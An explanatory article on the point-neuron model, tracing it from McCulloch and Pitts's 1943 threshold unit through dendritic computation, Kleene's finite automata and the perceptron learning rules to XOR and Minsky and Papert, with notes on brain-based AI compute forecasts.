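# The point-neuron model: from McCulloch and Pitts to active dendrites and AI forecasts

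## What a point neuron is

A point neuron is a mathematical model of a nerve cell that leaves out the cell's shape. All its inputs arrive at one place, the model adds them up, and it responds if the total is large enough. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the best-known early version in 1943. Neuroscientists still use point neurons to simulate large networks because they take little computation, and artificial neural networks consist almost entirely of them. Fitch (2023) writes in *Cellular computation and cognition* that the units in today's deep networks have changed little in eighty years, and that computational neuroscientists use the term "point neuron" to stress how much such units differ from real cells. Estimates of the brain's computing power, and the forecasts of artificial intelligence based on them, have mostly treated the brain as if it were made of point neurons.

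### The parts of a neuron

A pyramidal cell from the upper layers of the human cortex has a roughly cone-shaped cell body, or soma. Dendrites are the branching extensions that receive most of a neuron's inputs. One thick dendrite extends from the top of the cone toward the surface of the brain, and many thinner ones spread out from its base. A single long fiber, the axon, carries the cell's output away and splits into branches, whose ends meet other cells at synapses. At a typical synapse, a narrow gap separates the end of one cell's axon from another cell's dendrite.

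Pumps in the cell's membrane keep sodium, potassium and chloride ions at different concentrations inside and outside. This creates a voltage across the membrane, called the membrane potential, of about −65 millivolts (mV) at rest. Excitatory inputs raise it and inhibitory inputs hold it down. If it reaches a threshold near the start of the axon, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage rises sharply and falls back within about a millisecond. This spike, or action potential, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can release a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the gap and opens channels in the next cell.

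The effect of one spike on the next cell's voltage depends on the synapse, and modelers usually summarize it in one number, the synaptic weight. This number is an average, because a spike doesn't always trigger the release of neurotransmitter. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites release probabilities from under 10% at some synapses to over 90% at others.

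*Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues, 2018) describes detailed computer models of six pyramidal cells, built using tissue that surgeons had removed from patients' temporal lobes. It estimates that each cell has about 30,000 excitatory synapses. A 2025 review, *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, gives about 10,000 for the same type of cell in rodents. In the models, one active synapse raises the voltage by almost 13 mV in the tiny spine on which it sits, by about 10 mV in the dendrite just below, and by only 0.3 mV at the soma. About 134 synapses have to act at the same moment to give the cell an even chance of firing. These predictions come from models fitted to recordings and have wide error bars, but the fortyfold drop between spine and soma is far too large to be an artifact of the fitting. The cell's voltage therefore differs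 from place to place at a given moment, which means the cell is not isopotential.

### Three assumptions

A point neuron ignores all of that. It does so by way of three separate assumptions:

1. Position does not matter. An input has the same effect wherever on the cell it lands.
2. Inputs add linearly. Several inputs together have the effect that each has alone, summed.
3. There is one nonlinearity, and it acts at the output, when the cell turns the total into a spike or a number.

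The assumption about position still allows a point neuron to account for a synapse's distance from the soma. Signals from a distant synapse leak away on their way to the soma, and a smaller weight can reproduce that loss. But no fixed weight can reproduce an effect that depends on which other inputs are active nearby.

Experimenters can check linearity by activating a few synapses one at a time, adding up the responses, and comparing the sum with the response to activating all the synapses at once. In *Contribution of sublinear and supralinear dendritic integration to neuronal computations*, Tran-Van-Minh, Cazé and colleagues (2015) call the summation supralinear if the joint response exceeds the sum and sublinear if it falls short.

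A model can give up any one of the three and keep the other two. Linear addition is the first to fail, even in a cell with no dendrites. The current through an excitatory synapse depends on how far the membrane voltage is from the voltage at which that current stops, about 0 mV. A resting cell therefore starts with 65 mV of drive, and each active input reduces the drive for the others. If the open synapses' total conductance is *r* times the resting membrane's leak conductance, the voltage settles at 65 × *r*/(1 + *r*) mV above rest. One input with *r* = 0.1 gives 5.9 mV. Four such inputs give 18.6 mV, where linear addition would predict 23.6 mV. A synapse's position still doesn't matter, because the whole cell has one voltage, and a single threshold can still decide the output. As Tran-Van-Minh and colleagues point out, individual synapses are weak enough that the shortfall only becomes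 noticeable when many are active together.

An input's position can matter even when the other assumptions hold. If the dendrite is modeled as a passive cable, a leaky tube without channels that amplify, and each input as a fixed pulse of current, the pulses add exactly. But a pulse from far out reaches the soma later, smaller and more spread out than one from close by, so whether two inputs overlap in time at the soma depends on where they started. A modeler can also remove only the output nonlinearity, which leaves a linear unit in which position still doesn't matter. Such units are of little use in a network, because any stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single one.

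### The family of point models

Four models, of very different ages and purposes, share the single location. The simplest is the threshold unit, which takes inputs of 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight and fires if the total reaches a fixed value θ:

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, otherwise y = 0

The 1943 model is of this type, with some further restrictions. It has no voltage and represents time at most as a count of steps.

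The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron adds time. Its voltage *v* rises with the input current *I*, leaks back toward rest, and jumps to a reset value each time it reaches threshold, at which moment the model records a spike:

τ dv/dt = −(v − v_rest) + R·I(t), with a spike and a reset when v reaches threshold

Here *R* is the membrane's resistance, and the time constant τ determines how quickly the effect of an input decays. Cazé (2022), in *All neurons can perform linearly non-separable computations*, uses τ = 20 milliseconds, *R* = 20 megaohms, rest at −65 mV and threshold at −62 mV. With those values, a steady current must exceed 0.15 nanoamperes to make the cell fire, because 20 megaohms times 0.15 nanoamperes is 3 mV, the difference between rest and threshold.

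The integrate-and-fire model is usually dated to 1907 and credited to the French physiologist Louis Lapicque. Abbott (1999), in *Lapicque's introduction of the integrate-and-fire model neuron (1907)*, credits him with the whole model, including the reset. Brunel and van Rossum (2007), in *Lapicque's 1907 paper*, which accompanies a translation of the original, read the text more closely and disagree. Lapicque was stimulating the nerves of frogs to find out how strong and how long a pulse had to be to excite them. He described the membrane as a leaky capacitor but offered no hypothesis about how it resets after a spike. Brunel and van Rossum place the first papers to define and analyze the model in its present form in the 1960s, and they trace the name to the theorist Bruce Knight, who seems to have first used it in print in 1972.

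Integrate-and-fire models do not explain the spike; a rule inserts it. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had worked out the mechanism in 1952, and in a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model the spike emerges from sodium and potassium channels that open and close with the voltage:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na·m³h·(V − E_Na) − g_K·n⁴·(V − E_K) − g_L·(V − E_L)

*C* is the membrane's capacitance, each *g* is the maximum conductance of one kind of channel (*L* stands for the leak), and each *E* is the voltage at which that channel's current stops. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* range from 0 to 1 and track how far the channels have opened, and each follows its own equation. Inputs no longer add strictly linearly, because the channels respond continuously to the voltage, but where an input arrives still makes no difference. A model can therefore include detailed biophysics and still be a point neuron. Representing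 position requires a compartmental model, which joins many such pieces, each with its own voltage.

The unit of deep learning goes the other way and drops the biophysics:

y = f(w·x + b)

The inputs *x* can now be any numbers, w·x is their weighted sum, *b* is an adjustable offset, and *f* is a simple nonlinear function, often one that leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If *f* is a step from 0 to 1 and *b* equals −θ, this is the threshold unit again. People who interpret *y* biologically usually liken it to a firing rate, the number of spikes in a given period.

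### Four inputs on one branch or on four

A point neuron's response does not depend on where its inputs land on the cell. Suppose a neuron receives four equal inputs, each worth 1 at the soma when it acts alone. In one trial, all four land on the same dendritic branch. In the other, each lands on a different branch. A point neuron adds the inputs to get 4 in both trials, so it must respond the same way in both. In a cell where position matters, the two responses can differ.

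In the next two kinds of cell, the branches have rules of their own. In the first, a branch passes on one or two inputs unchanged, but three or more trigger a local spike worth 6 at the soma. In the second, a branch saturates and delivers 1 however many inputs it receives. The table shows the totals at the soma and the response for two soma thresholds.

| Cell | Total, one branch | Total, four branches | Soma threshold 3 | Soma threshold 5 |
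|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point neuron | 4 | 4 | fires both times | silent both times |
| Branches with local spikes | 6 | 4 | fires both times | fires only for one branch |
| Saturating branches | 1 | 4 | fires only for four branches | silent both times |

Tran-Van-Minh and colleagues call the behavior in the second row cluster-sensitive and the behavior in the third scatter-sensitive. They also stress that the behavior depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 3, the cell with local spikes behaves exactly like the point neuron, so an experimenter who found no effect of position at one threshold could not conclude that the branches were passive.

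Cazé (2022) gives a version of the test in which the wiring is fixed and no choice of weights lets a point neuron succeed. Inputs 1 and 2 share one branch, and inputs 3 and 4 share another. The cell should stay silent when 1 and 2 are active, or 3 and 4, and fire when 1 and 3 are active, or 2 and 4. For a threshold unit, silence requires w₁ + w₂ < θ and w₃ + w₄ < θ, so all four weights together must sum to less than 2θ. Firing requires w₁ + w₃ ≥ θ and w₂ + w₄ ≥ θ, so the same four weights must sum to at least 2θ. No weights satisfy both conditions. A cell with two saturating branches and a soma threshold of 2 can do this, because two active inputs deliver 1 to the soma if they share a branch and 2 if they are on different branches.

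Cazé's own cell is an integrate-and-fire neuron with one voltage throughout, in which each pair of inputs shares a conductance that cannot exceed 100 picosiemens. Two inputs from the same pair therefore reach only 100 picosiemens together, while two from different pairs reach 200. The position of an input thus matters even though the cell has a single voltage. Cazé's paper predicts that real cells of this compact kind work the same way, but leaves the prediction to be tested by experiment.

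The number of such tasks grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions* (Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin, 2013) reports a computer search for the yes-or-no functions that a threshold unit gains from one extra branch with local spikes. The search used only excitatory inputs and counted functions that differ only in the order of their inputs as one. It found 3 new functions with four inputs, 89 with five, and more than 9,000 with six.

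*A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (Stingl, Draguhn and Both, 2024) reports that simultaneous inputs to different dendrites may add linearly at the soma, whereas inputs close together on one branch can add supralinearly. In models by Eyal and colleagues, it takes about 20 synapses on a single branch, give or take 10, to start a local spike there, and about 25 such spikes could occur independently in one pyramidal cell. It is still hard to establish how often natural activity meets those conditions. When Carlsmith surveyed the field in 2020, nobody could record from all of a neuron's synapses at once. Without such recordings, it remains possible that the living brain seldom uses a capacity seen in models or in dish experiments.

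Networks of point neurons can also do all of this, but they need more units. Three are enough for the task with fixed wiring. One fires for input 1 or 2, another fires for input 3 or 4, and the third fires when the first two both fire.

### The three equivalences

That ratio of one cell to three units matters for AI forecasts that start from the brain. To compare a brain with an artificial network, forecasters usually count one neuron as one unit, one synapse as one parameter (a number that training adjusts), and one spike arriving at a synapse as one or a few arithmetic operations. Carlsmith reasons that if a spike matters only because it shifts the next cell's voltage by the synaptic weight, a computer can reproduce it with a single addition, which is one FLOP, or floating-point operation. If the inputs are graded firing rates, as in artificial networks, each has to be multiplied by its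 weight and then added, which makes two. Both counts are correct only if inputs add linearly. Counting one parameter per synapse also assumes that a synapse's place on the cell holds no information beyond its weight, and counting one unit per neuron assumes that the cell's branches have no thresholds of their own. The question for the forecasts is how much their results would change if a real neuron were equivalent to many units.

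## The 1943 threshold unit of McCulloch and Pitts

In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist in his mid-forties, and Walter Pitts, a self-taught logician of twenty, published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* in the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*. The paper presents a theory of how nerve cells could carry out logical reasoning. It begins with a short account of the nervous system as "a net of neurons, each having a soma and an axon". It places every synapse between the axon of one neuron and the soma of another, and does not mention dendrites.

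By 1943, anatomists had been drawing dendrites for more than fifty years. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish anatomist who did most to establish that neurons are separate cells, had concluded by the early 1890s that signals enter a neuron through its dendrites and soma and leave through its axon. He had also described the tiny spines on dendrites and suggested that axons make contact there, though these contacts weren't seen clearly until electron microscopes showed them in the 1950s. McCulloch almost certainly knew about this work. Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, describes the six years he spent at Yale studying the connections between areas of the cortex, which trained him thoroughly in the brain's anatomy. He and Pitts give no specific reason for leaving dendrites out, saying only that they may choose the physical assumptions "most convenient for the calculus".

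### Why a spike looked like a proposition

McCulloch had been looking since the 1920s for an atom of thought, which he called a psychon. It was a mental event so simple that it either happens or does not, and that happens only if its cause has happened. Around 1929 it occurred to him that the spikes of neurons fit this description. Physiologists had established by then that nerves respond all or none, meaning that a stimulus below threshold produces no impulse and any stimulus above it produces a full one. A proposition in logic is likewise either true or false.

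If a neuron fires only when two others both fired a moment earlier, its spike implies that both fired, just as "A and B" implies A and implies B. McCulloch went further and held that spikes have meanings, and that a theory of these implications would therefore explain how a brain can know anything. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, expects most readers to find that step fallacious, but the results about networks do not depend on it.

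Pitts had learned to model neurons in the physicist Nicolas Rashevsky's group at the University of Chicago. Rashevsky had also founded the journal that published the 1943 paper. His group described nerve activity with differential equations, in which the excitatory and inhibitory effects of a fiber's inputs determined how often it fired. One member, Alston Householder, assumed that a fiber under constant stimulation settles at an activity level that is a linear function of the stimulus. Fibers with such graded activity resemble the units of today's deep networks more closely than the on-off neurons of 1943 do. Pitts generalized Householder's work and simplified it by assuming that signals take the same time to pass through every fiber and its synapse, which let him count time in steps. According to Piccinini, nobody in the group used logic or the theory of computation to describe the brain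 until McCulloch began working with Pitts.

Rashevsky defended such models against biologists who found them too simple. Physicists, he wrote, study ideal fluids and material points, which do not exist, and still apply the results to real things, "at least within certain limits". A theory approaches reality gradually. By that standard, leaving out dendrites was a legitimate first step, provided somebody later worked out where the simplification fails.

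### The five assumptions

McCulloch and Pitts base their calculus on five physical assumptions:

1. A neuron either fires or does not.
2. To make a neuron fire, a fixed number of its synapses must be active within a short period. This number does not depend on the neuron's previous activity or on position on the neuron.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at synapses.
4. An active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing at that moment, whatever else arrives.
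5. The structure of the network does not change.

The assumption about delay reintroduces Pitts's time steps. All neurons follow the same clock, and what happens in one step affects only the next. This allowed McCulloch and Pitts to replace differential equations with logic.

The second assumption makes this a point neuron, because it rules out any effect of where a synapse sits on the cell. The original phrase is "position on the neuron". Piccinini's study, which otherwise follows the text very closely, prints "position of the neuron", which a reader could take to mean the neuron's place in the network.

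McCulloch and Pitts's introduction fits poorly with their assumption, two pages later, that the position of synapses does not affect how many are needed to fire a neuron. They report in the introduction that a neuron fires when impulses reach enough "neighboring synapses" within a quarter of a millisecond, which suggests that the synapses have to be close together. They also offer two explanations of inhibition. An inhibitory synapse might produce a substance that raises the neuron's threshold, or it might sit where the local disturbance it causes opposes the effect of the excitatory synapses. They prefer the second explanation because experiments with electrical stimulation had already shown that position can have such effects.

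McCulloch and Pitts also wrongly stated that a single neuron cannot add up impulses that arrive more than a quarter of a millisecond apart. The time constant in Cazé's integrate-and-fire model is 20 milliseconds, 80 times as long.

### The firing rule and the logic gates

Let *x*₁ to *x*ₚ be a neuron's excitatory inputs, each of them 0 or 1. The firing rule is then:

y(t + 1) = 1 if n₁x₁(t) + … + nₚxₚ(t) ≥ θ and no inhibitory input is active at time t; otherwise y(t + 1) = 0

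Each *n* is the number of synapses that one axon makes on the neuron, so an axon with two synapses counts twice. In the original formula the sum must exceed θ, which only shifts the threshold by one. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the spike, however strong the excitation.

The basic networks in the paper use neurons that need two active excitatory synapses:

| Function | Synapses from A | Synapses from B | The neuron fires if |
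|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 2 excitatory | 2 excitatory | at least one input was active |
| A and B | 1 excitatory | 1 excitatory | both inputs were active |
| A and not B | 2 excitatory | 1 inhibitory | A was active and B was silent |

The table has no plain NOT because a NOT neuron would have to fire when its only input is silent, and these neurons never fire without excitation. McCulloch and Pitts prove more generally that a network without loops can realize a logical expression only if the expression is false whenever all its parts are false. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) gives the usual remedy of adding a source of excitation that is active at every step. If A is always active, "A and not B" is the same as "not B".

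With AND, OR and NOT, a network can reproduce any truth table. For each row in which the output should be 1, one part of the network detects exactly that combination of inputs, and a final OR neuron fires if any of the detectors did. The method works even for functions that no single unit can compute, such as "one or the other but not both". As Dehghani points out, though, the number of detectors can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The construction proves that a suitable network exists but doesn't show whether a brain has the resources to build it.

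Because every neuron adds a time step, the networks can also respond to sequences. A cold object that touches the skin very briefly can feel hot, and McCulloch and Pitts design a network to explain this. Their heat neuron fires at time *t* if the heat receptor fired at *t* − 1, or if the cold receptor fired at *t* − 3 but not at *t* − 2. Their cold neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both *t* − 2 and *t* − 1. A touch that lasts one step therefore activates only the heat neuron, while a longer touch activates the cold neuron first. They note that other networks could produce the same illusion, so we cannot tell from the illusion alone which one the brain uses.

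The weighted sum in later models differs from this rule mainly in how it treats inhibition. Every excitatory synapse in the 1943 model counts as one, but several synapses from the same axon can act as a larger weight. For example, two inputs with weights of 0.5 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.75 are equivalent to inputs with two synapses and one synapse and a threshold of 3. In a weighted sum, an inhibitory input with a weight of −1 cancels one unit of excitation, so more excitation can outweigh it, whereas in the 1943 model an active inhibitory input prevents firing however much excitation there is. A weighted unit can reproduce this veto with a large enough negative weight, but a single neuron with a veto cannot reproduce every weighted unit.

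The 1943 model also lacks a learning rule. The network's designer chooses how many synapses each axon makes, and the number stays fixed. Methods for learning weights came later.

### The equivalence theorems

McCulloch and Pitts knew that some of their assumptions were doubtful or false. Experiments had not settled whether inhibition is absolute, a neuron's threshold changes after it fires, and learning alters the connections. They responded with theorems about equivalent networks. Two assumptions are equivalent in their sense if, for every network that obeys one of them, there is a network that obeys the other and gives the same results, though perhaps not in the same time. The replacement may have different wiring and more neurons. McCulloch and Pitts apply this idea to four features of real nervous systems:

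- **Relative inhibition.** Suppose that an inhibitory synapse only raises the threshold by one. A logical expression can still describe when the neuron fires, and the general construction turns that expression into a network with vetoes. In the other direction, an inhibitory axon that makes enough synapses has the effect of a veto.
- **Extinction.** A neuron that has just fired may be harder to excite for a while. Loops of different lengths that lead from the neuron back to itself can have the same effect, because each delivers inhibition after a different delay.
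- **Temporal summation.** If a neuron adds up inputs that arrive at different times, chains of extra neurons can delay the early ones until all of them arrive together. Ordinary summation, which the authors call spatial because it adds simultaneous inputs from different synapses, then gives the same result.
- **Learning.** Suppose that an ineffective synapse becomes effective once it is active at a moment when the neuron fires. A loop of neurons can record the same event by starting to pass a spike around and never stopping.

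The theorem on temporal summation corrects the mistake about timing, at least formally. A larger network of cells that retain nothing from earlier time steps can do anything that a cell adding up inputs over many steps can do.

McCulloch and Pitts warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation." They believed that extinction depends on continuous electrical and chemical changes in the cell. Learning, they wrote, is a lasting change that can survive sleep, anesthesia, convulsions and coma, and a spike running around a loop could hardly survive all of those. The loops show that the logic still applies to a brain that learns, but they are not a proposal about how it learns.

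### What a theorem about dendrites would have to prove

None of these theorems deals with the position of synapses. To justify omitting dendrites in the same way, McCulloch and Pitts would have had to prove that any network of cells in which synapse position matters has an equivalent network of point neurons.

McCulloch and Pitts's own methods can supply much of the proof. If time runs in steps, each dendritic branch is either active or inactive, and the cell stays silent without input, then a logical expression of the kind they had already shown how to build describes when the cell fires. Each branch with its own threshold becomes an extra neuron, which collects the branch's inputs and passes the result to the soma one step later. Cazé's cell with two saturating branches becomes three units in this way. Graded voltages are harder to accommodate, because a modeler would first have to round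 them to a finite number of levels. McCulloch and Pitts round changes in the threshold to the nearest whole number, on the grounds that smaller differences have no effect in natural conditions. A modeler would have to show that the same is true of voltages in dendrites.

The omission is therefore defensible if the question is what networks of neurons can compute at all, as it was for McCulloch and Pitts. It is much harder to defend if the question is how many neurons a computation takes, because equivalence sets no limit on the size of the replacement network. If each of the roughly 25 independent local spikes in Eyal and colleagues' model of a pyramidal cell counts as a threshold unit, replacing that one cell takes 26 units, including one for the soma. The two networks would be equivalent in the 1943 sense, but a forecaster who counted one unit per neuron would undercount by a factor of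 26.

### Von Neumann's computer elements

Neurobiologists took little notice of the theory. Jerome Lettvin, a close friend of Pitts, recalled that their whole field ignored it, but that it inspired the people who later created artificial intelligence.

Within two years, the mathematician John von Neumann had applied the model to computer design. His *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) described an electronic computer that would keep its instructions in the same memory as its data, and the only publication it cited was the 1943 paper. Von Neumann wrote that a digital computer needs elements that have distinct states and can trigger one another, such as telegraph relays or vacuum tubes, and that the neurons of higher animals are such elements. He kept the veto and the fixed delay, and he listed what he was ignoring: thresholds, temporal summation, relative inhibition and the after-effects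 of earlier activity. The list does not mention dendrites, perhaps because the 1943 paper had already left them out.

Von Neumann's basic element was even simpler than the 1943 neuron. One excitatory synapse was normally enough to trigger it, and he only occasionally used thresholds of 2 and 3. McCulloch and Pitts had reported no known case of a single synapse making a neuron fire. This hardly mattered for von Neumann's purpose, since he wanted to work out the logic of a machine made of vacuum tubes, which have no dendrites. He noted that tubes could respond in about a microsecond, while a human neuron took about a millisecond and a practical relay ten milliseconds or more. Piccinini explains that building circuits from a few standard logical parts became a basic technique of computer design. Von Neumann returned to the comparison with the brain in a book published in 1958.

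### Finite nets and Turing machines

In their 1943 paper, McCulloch and Pitts say that a neural network can match a Turing machine if it is given a tape and the means to read and operate it. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape on which it can read and write. Without the tape, they say, a network with loops can compute some of the same numbers, "but no others, and not all of them". They call these results easy to show but prove none of them, although the paper is commonly said to have proved that neural networks are Turing complete, meaning that they can compute anything a Turing machine can.

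McCulloch himself helped spread the error. He later wrote to a colleague that such networks can compute any computable number, without mentioning the tape. Piccinini cites a 2000 article by the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Idan Segev that still made the claim.

The tape matters because a network of *N* on-off neurons has at most 2^N possible states. If its input stays constant, each state determines the next, so within 2^N steps the network must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle forever. Dehghani gives an example with three neurons. At each step, the first copies the second, the second copies the third, and the third fires if the first was active and the second was not. Starting from 101, the network passes through 011 and 110 and then cycles through 100, 001 and 010. A Turing machine never has to repeat itself because it can keep writing on fresh tape. Dendrites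 would add states, but the number would still be finite, so the same limit would apply, as it does to any real computer with a fixed amount of memory.

In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, the logician Stephen Kleene (1951) worked out exactly which patterns in its past input a finite network can recognize. A network recognizes a pattern if a particular neuron fires once the pattern has occurred. Kleene wrote this as a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, and a paper with the same title followed in 1956. He found the 1943 treatment of loops "obscure" and started afresh, but he kept the neuron that consists of a soma and axons.

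The patterns that a finite network can recognize are those that Kleene called regular. They are built from patterns of fixed length by three operations: either of two patterns, one pattern followed by another, or one pattern followed by any number of repetitions of another. A network can track whether an input neuron has fired an even number of times, because this takes only two states. No finite network can always tell whether two input neurons have fired equally often, because the difference between the two counts can exceed any fixed number of states. Computer scientists now call such sets of patterns regular languages, and *Regular Languages* (Yu, 1997) traces their study back to the nets of McCulloch and Pitts.

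Kleene also proved a more general result about finite automata, which are machines made of a finite number of parts, each with a finite number of possible states. He showed that networks of McCulloch-Pitts neurons can produce any behavior that a finite automaton can. Kleene does not mention dendrites, but his result applies to a cell whose branches have a finite number of states and change them in steps. Such a cell is a finite automaton, so some network of point neurons can take its place.

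Kleene thought it implausible that any of the available models fitted real neurons exactly, or that an organism would rely on the firing of a single cell for important information. His theorem does not specify the size of the replacement network, which can vary widely in his own examples. One pattern, which covers two inputs over three time steps, takes 40 separate detectors with the general method, but Kleene draws a net of only a few neurons that detects the same pattern.

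## How synapses became adjustable weights, 1949 to 1989

The networks that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943 do only what their designer wired them to do. Nobody sets a brain's synapses one by one, so a theory of the brain also has to explain how connections acquire useful strengths. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, a growth process or metabolic change in one or both cells makes the first better at firing the second.

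Hebb thought it most likely that the knobs at the end of the first cell's axon grow and touch more of the second cell's soma. He used "soma" to mean the cell body and dendrites together, so dendrites were part of the theory, but only as extra surface for contacts.

Hebb's idea was a conjecture. In 1973, Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo published the first detailed evidence of a lasting increase in synaptic strength, which they found in rabbit brains. Later accounts often present Hebb's idea as more certain and narrower than it was. *Rise of artificial general intelligence*, for example, calls it a discovery and credits Hebb with observing that learning changes the connections but not how the cells work. Hebb's wording allowed for changes elsewhere in the cell.

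Modelers usually write the postulate as a rule for one number per connection:

Δw = η·x·y

Here *x* is the activity of the sending cell, *y* is that of the receiving cell, and η is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. If activities are never negative, the weights can only grow. The rule also does not depend on whether the network's answer was right, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hebbian learning as the best-known kind of unsupervised learning, or learning without a target answer.

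### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, acknowledged a large debt to Hebb but criticized the logical tradition of McCulloch and Pitts. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he argued that their networks needed connections and timing far more exact than any nervous system could provide, and that refining them would never produce a theory of biological intelligence. He assumed instead that the brain's wiring is largely random at birth and differs from one animal to the next, and he analyzed it with probability theory.

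A perceptron in the 1958 paper has a retina of sensory points, a set of association units (A-units), and a few response units. Each A-unit receives excitatory and inhibitory signals from randomly chosen points on the retina and fires if their algebraic sum reaches a threshold. Enough excitation can therefore outweigh inhibition, whereas in the 1943 model any active inhibitory input prevented a neuron from firing.

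Learning in Rosenblatt's perceptron changed the "value" of an A-unit. This could be the amplitude, frequency or timing of the unit's impulses, or their chance of getting through, and it probably depended on the metabolic condition of the cell and its membrane. The value belonged to the whole A-unit, so a unit connected to three responses would send impulses of the same value to all three. The first number that a perceptron learned therefore described a cell rather than a synapse.

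Rosenblatt compared several rules for changing the values. In the simplest, an A-unit gains one unit of value for each moment it is active and keeps it. In another, active cells gain at the expense of inactive ones, so the total stays constant. He calculated that a perceptron could memorize arbitrary labels for random patterns of dots but would do no better than chance on new patterns. If each class consisted of similar shapes, such as squares in one and circles in the other, the perceptron would eventually do as well on new examples as on those it had already seen. Simulations of related systems on an IBM 704 computer confirmed the main predictions.

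Rosenblatt (1962) calls the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition", and admits that it simplifies biology to make analysis possible.

### The perceptron rule, run by hand

As Dehghani points out, the learning rule that textbooks now attach to the perceptron took shape in the literature after 1958. It gives each connection to the output unit its own weight and changes the weights only after a mistake:

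w ← w + (d − y)·x and θ ← θ − (d − y)

The target *d* and the output *y* are each 0 or 1. If the unit should have fired but did not, the weights of all active inputs rise by one and the threshold falls by one. If it fired when it should not have, the changes are reversed. Rosenblatt's team also built a machine with physical weights, the Mark I Perceptron. It had 400 photocells as its retina, and electric motors adjusted its weights by turning potentiometers (variable resistors).

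The function "A and not B", which McCulloch and Pitts wired by hand with a veto, is a short test case. The two weights and the threshold θ start at 0, and the unit fires if the weighted sum of its inputs is at least θ.

| Active inputs | Target | Total and threshold | Output | w_A, w_B, θ afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1, wrong | 0, 0, 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0, wrong | 1, 0, 0 |
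| B | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1, wrong | 1, −1, 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0, right | 1, −1, 1 |

In a second round the totals are 0, 1, −1 and 0 against a threshold of 1, so the unit fires only when A is active without B, and the rule makes no further changes. Training has made B inhibitory. Real synapses do not generally switch between excitation and inhibition, and a cortical neuron usually either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Rosenblatt's 1958 paper includes a version in which each A-unit is permanently excitatory or inhibitory, which he considered more biologically plausible but found less efficient.

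The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that runs like this one come to an end. If any set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, the rule will make only a finite number of mistakes, whatever the order of the examples. Albert Novikoff's proof from 1962 takes a few lines. Treat the threshold as one more weight, on an input that is always active, and collect all the weights into a vector **w**. Let **u** be a vector of length 1 that classifies every example correctly with a margin of at least γ, and let *R* be the length of the longest input vector. Each correction moves **w** at least γ further in the direction of **u**. It also adds at most *R*² to the squared length of **w**, because the rule makes a correction only when **w** gives the wrong answer. After *k* corrections, therefore:

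kγ ≤ w·u ≤ |w| ≤ R√k, and so k ≤ (R/γ)²

For "A and not B", *R*² is 3 and the best possible γ is 1/3, so the theorem guarantees at most 27 mistakes, and the run above had three.

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, two electrical engineers at Stanford, published a different rule in 1960. They measured the error before the threshold, as the difference between the target and the weighted sum:

Δw = η·(d − w·x)·x

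If the target is 1, the sum is 0.4 and η is 0.1, the weight of each input with a value of 1 rises by 0.06. A perceptron's weights don't change when it already classifies an example correctly, but the Widrow-Hoff rule keeps adjusting them until the sum is close to the target. Each step moves the weights in a direction that reduces the squared error, which varies smoothly with the weights. The method that trains deep networks extends this idea to several layers.

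### XOR, and what Minsky and Papert proved

The convergence theorem applies only if suitable weights exist. For exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is active, they do not. A threshold unit that computed XOR would have to meet four conditions:

- It is silent when neither input is active, so θ > 0.
- It fires for the first input alone, so w₁ ≥ θ.
- It fires for the second input alone, so w₂ ≥ θ.
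- It is silent when both are active, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. On a graph of the two inputs, no straight line separates the cases where the unit should fire from those where it should not, so the perceptron rule would never stop adjusting the weights.

Two stages solve the problem. One unit fires if at least one input is active and another fires only if both are. The output unit gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, with a threshold of 1:

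| Inputs | At least one | Both | Total at the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, proves limits on a machine with one layer of fixed detectors, each connected to some of the points in a picture, and a single threshold unit that adds up the detectors' weighted outputs. For the machine to compute parity, which is true if the number of active points is odd, at least one detector must be connected to every point. On the Mark I's retina, that would mean all 400 photocells. For deciding whether a figure is in one connected piece, the number of points a detector needs also grows without limit as the picture gets larger. XOR is parity with two points. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers can compute it, though they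 are often credited with showing that neural networks cannot.

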